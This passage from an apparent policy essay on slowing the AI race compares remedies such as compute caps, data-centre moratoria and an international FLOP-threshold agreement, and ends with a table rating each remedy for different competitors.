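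### Caps on computing

A cap on compute is easier to measure than a limit on capabilities. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies might have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors inside the companies would check the allocation, but they wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research, because the companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25 percent. Lifland and colleagues also suggest making companies wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. That is far longer than the waits Anthropic has adopted or Amodei has proposed.

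Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of a company's compute, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosion of self-improving AI by about a year. They call this a rough estimate. A company could try to evade the cap by describing research as customer service, and better algorithms would let it do more research with its 15 percent.

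This kind of cap has a mixed effect on fear of irrelevance. Models would improve more slowly, so a company that was behind would have more time to reach the quality customers expect. But the computing taken from research would go largely to customers, whose share rises from 19 to 51 percent in Larsen and Dean's illustration. Assistants would then reach people faster, which could make the platform shift happen sooner if existing assistants are already good enough to cause it.

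A cap on data centres would slow both research and service. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres in July 2026. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that AI advocates worried other Democrats would follow. By December a stricter state bill was on its way to Hochul's desk (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, 2026). A national moratorium has support from both parties, including the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who has introduced a bill (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026). Other House Democrats joined the call on 17 November (News From The States, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026).

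Opponents of data centres mostly complain about electricity bills, noise and pollution rather than the pace of AI. A state can enforce a moratorium on new data centres by refusing permits, but developers can build in the next state, so the moratorium has much the same weakness as a pact with one competitor. Even under a national ban, companies could build in other countries or put faster chips into existing buildings. A ban would also protect the companies that already own most of the computers. A firm afraid of being shut out would have good reason to get its building permits before the ban began, so just debating a ban could speed up construction.

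*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a joint American and Chinese cap on the gigawatts of new data centres. Inspectors would check compliance much as they do at nuclear sites. Each country would declare its largest data centres, which are visible from space, keep a record of its chips, and admit inspectors at short notice. Other nations could exceed the cap to serve their own people, which makes the proposal more attractive to countries that fear exclusion. A country could try to evade the cap by spreading its chips over many smaller sites.

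### An international agreement

The most detailed plan for a worldwide limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think superintelligence could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition of as many countries as possible. Their draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic that chips perform:

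| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |

Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much compute as the agreement would allow, so developers could not train even a model of that size in the same way again. People could still use existing models.

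The agreement would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. At 40 percent of their top speed, 16 H100s take about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so a hidden group that small poses little danger at first. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. After three years, the same chips could reach the same capability in a little over two months. The agreement would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms, and inspectors would interview the thousands of people able to do it.

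Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through purchase records, electricity use and informants. The coalition would deny chips to countries outside the agreement. It would respond to violators first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt their work in other ways. The most likely forms of evasion are secret government projects, AI methods that need little computing, and work in countries that never joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years. Their argument has the same structure as the example with six developers.

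Experts disagree about where to cap AI training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set caps, ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, better algorithms would make up that thousandfold difference in about six years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that international proposals depend on techniques that aren't yet reliable enough, such as meters built into chips. Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have physical access to the machines. They acknowledge that no government has the political will for such an agreement now.

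Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them, and in return the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology. Most countries have kept to it, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and then tested a bomb in 2006. Scher and colleagues would likewise offer members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

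Amodei's coalition of democracies, by contrast, would share chips among its members and deny them to outsiders, to make staying outside less and less attractive. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join. Until then, the plan gives a country that doesn't expect to be admitted a stronger reason to build its own chips and models quickly.

### Do these remedies also answer fear of a rival?

Guaranteed access does little for anyone who fears domination by one competitor. Altman would hardly have dropped his plan for OpenAI in 2015 if Google had promised to sell him its AI at a fair price. American officials would be no calmer about China if Chinese companies guaranteed them a supply of models, and they might worry more about becoming dependent on China. Access helps more when competitors fear losing only money. A leader that has to share its technology gains less from leading, so its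 competitors lose less by coming second.

Limits that apply to everyone could ease both the fear of irrelevance and the fear of rivals, but easing the fear of rivals takes more checking. A search company worried about irrelevance wants to know what its customers will be able to buy, which it can see for itself. A lab worried about a rival's secret progress has to know what is happening inside the rival's data centres. An agreement with weak inspections might therefore reassure the search company but leave the lab racing.

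Such limits are also the hardest to obtain. If six developers each had an independent 80 percent chance of accepting one, there would be only a 26 percent chance that all six did. Governments can bind companies that would never agree, but then the governments would all have to agree. Companies may also support limits in principle but disagree about which ones. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman favour limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also defend competition between companies as a way to prevent concentrated power.

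### The incentive to invest

The usual objection to cheap access is that nobody will pay to build what everyone may use. Suppose a model costs 100 to develop and has a 60 percent chance of success. If a successful model earns 200, the developer can expect 120 and builds it. If a regulator holds the price down so that a successful model earns only 150, the developer can expect 90 and doesn't build it. In a 2004 case about the telephone-leasing rules, the Supreme Court similarly warned that forced sharing might make both a network's owner and its rivals less willing to invest.

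In principle, a regulator can avoid this outcome by allowing a price that covers the cost of failures as well as successes. In the example, the developer breaks even if a successful model earns about 167. A buyer who wants protection from exclusion needs only a price it can accept and confidence that the supply will continue.

Forced sharing doesn't always reduce innovation, either. In 1956 the American government settled an antitrust case against the Bell telephone company by making it license its existing patents for free. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in 2020 that innovation then increased in other industries, especially among young and small companies. They found no increase in telecommunications, where Bell could still shut out competitors by other means.

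A weaker incentive to invest in more capable models is partly an advantage for people who think AI is advancing too fast. But low prices could also leave less money for safety work. If low prices drove out all but one or two suppliers, everyone else would have to depend on those suppliers, and fear of irrelevance would become fear of a rival again.

The table compares the remedies for three kinds of participant. Platform companies and model companies can both fear irrelevance, but cheap access to models affects them in opposite ways.

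| Mechanism | Platform company that fears irrelevance | Model company that fears irrelevance | Company or state that fears one rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pact with one competitor | Helps little | Helps little | Helps a lot, if it can check | Other developers carry on |
| Guaranteed access | Helps a lot | Can make the fear worse | Helps little against domination | The guarantee may not last |
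| Interoperability and portability | Helps somewhat | Makes customers easier to win and to lose | Helps little | Enforcement is slow |
| Open weights | Help a lot | Make the fear worse | Help little | The next version may not be open |
| Public computers | Help little | Help little | Don't help | Far too small for frontier training |
| Windfall Clause | Helps little | Helps little | Helps somewhat, if it limits the winner's gains | Companies may abandon it when profits come |
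| Promise to assist the leader | Helps little | Helps somewhat, if the assistant gets a share | Helps only if the rival is trusted | The company judges its own promise |
| Licensing | Helps somewhat | Helps somewhat | Helps if it covers unreleased models | Small and foreign developers may escape it |
| Cap on research computing | Slows the rise in quality but may speed adoption | Gives laggards time | Helps a lot, if auditors are reliable | Better algorithms |
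| Cap on data centres | Helps those that already have capacity | Hurts those that need to rent more | Helps if the rival is also bound | Construction moves elsewhere |
| International agreement | Helps, though existing models remain | Helps, but cheap existing models still compete | Helps a lot, if inspections work | No government has the political will yet |
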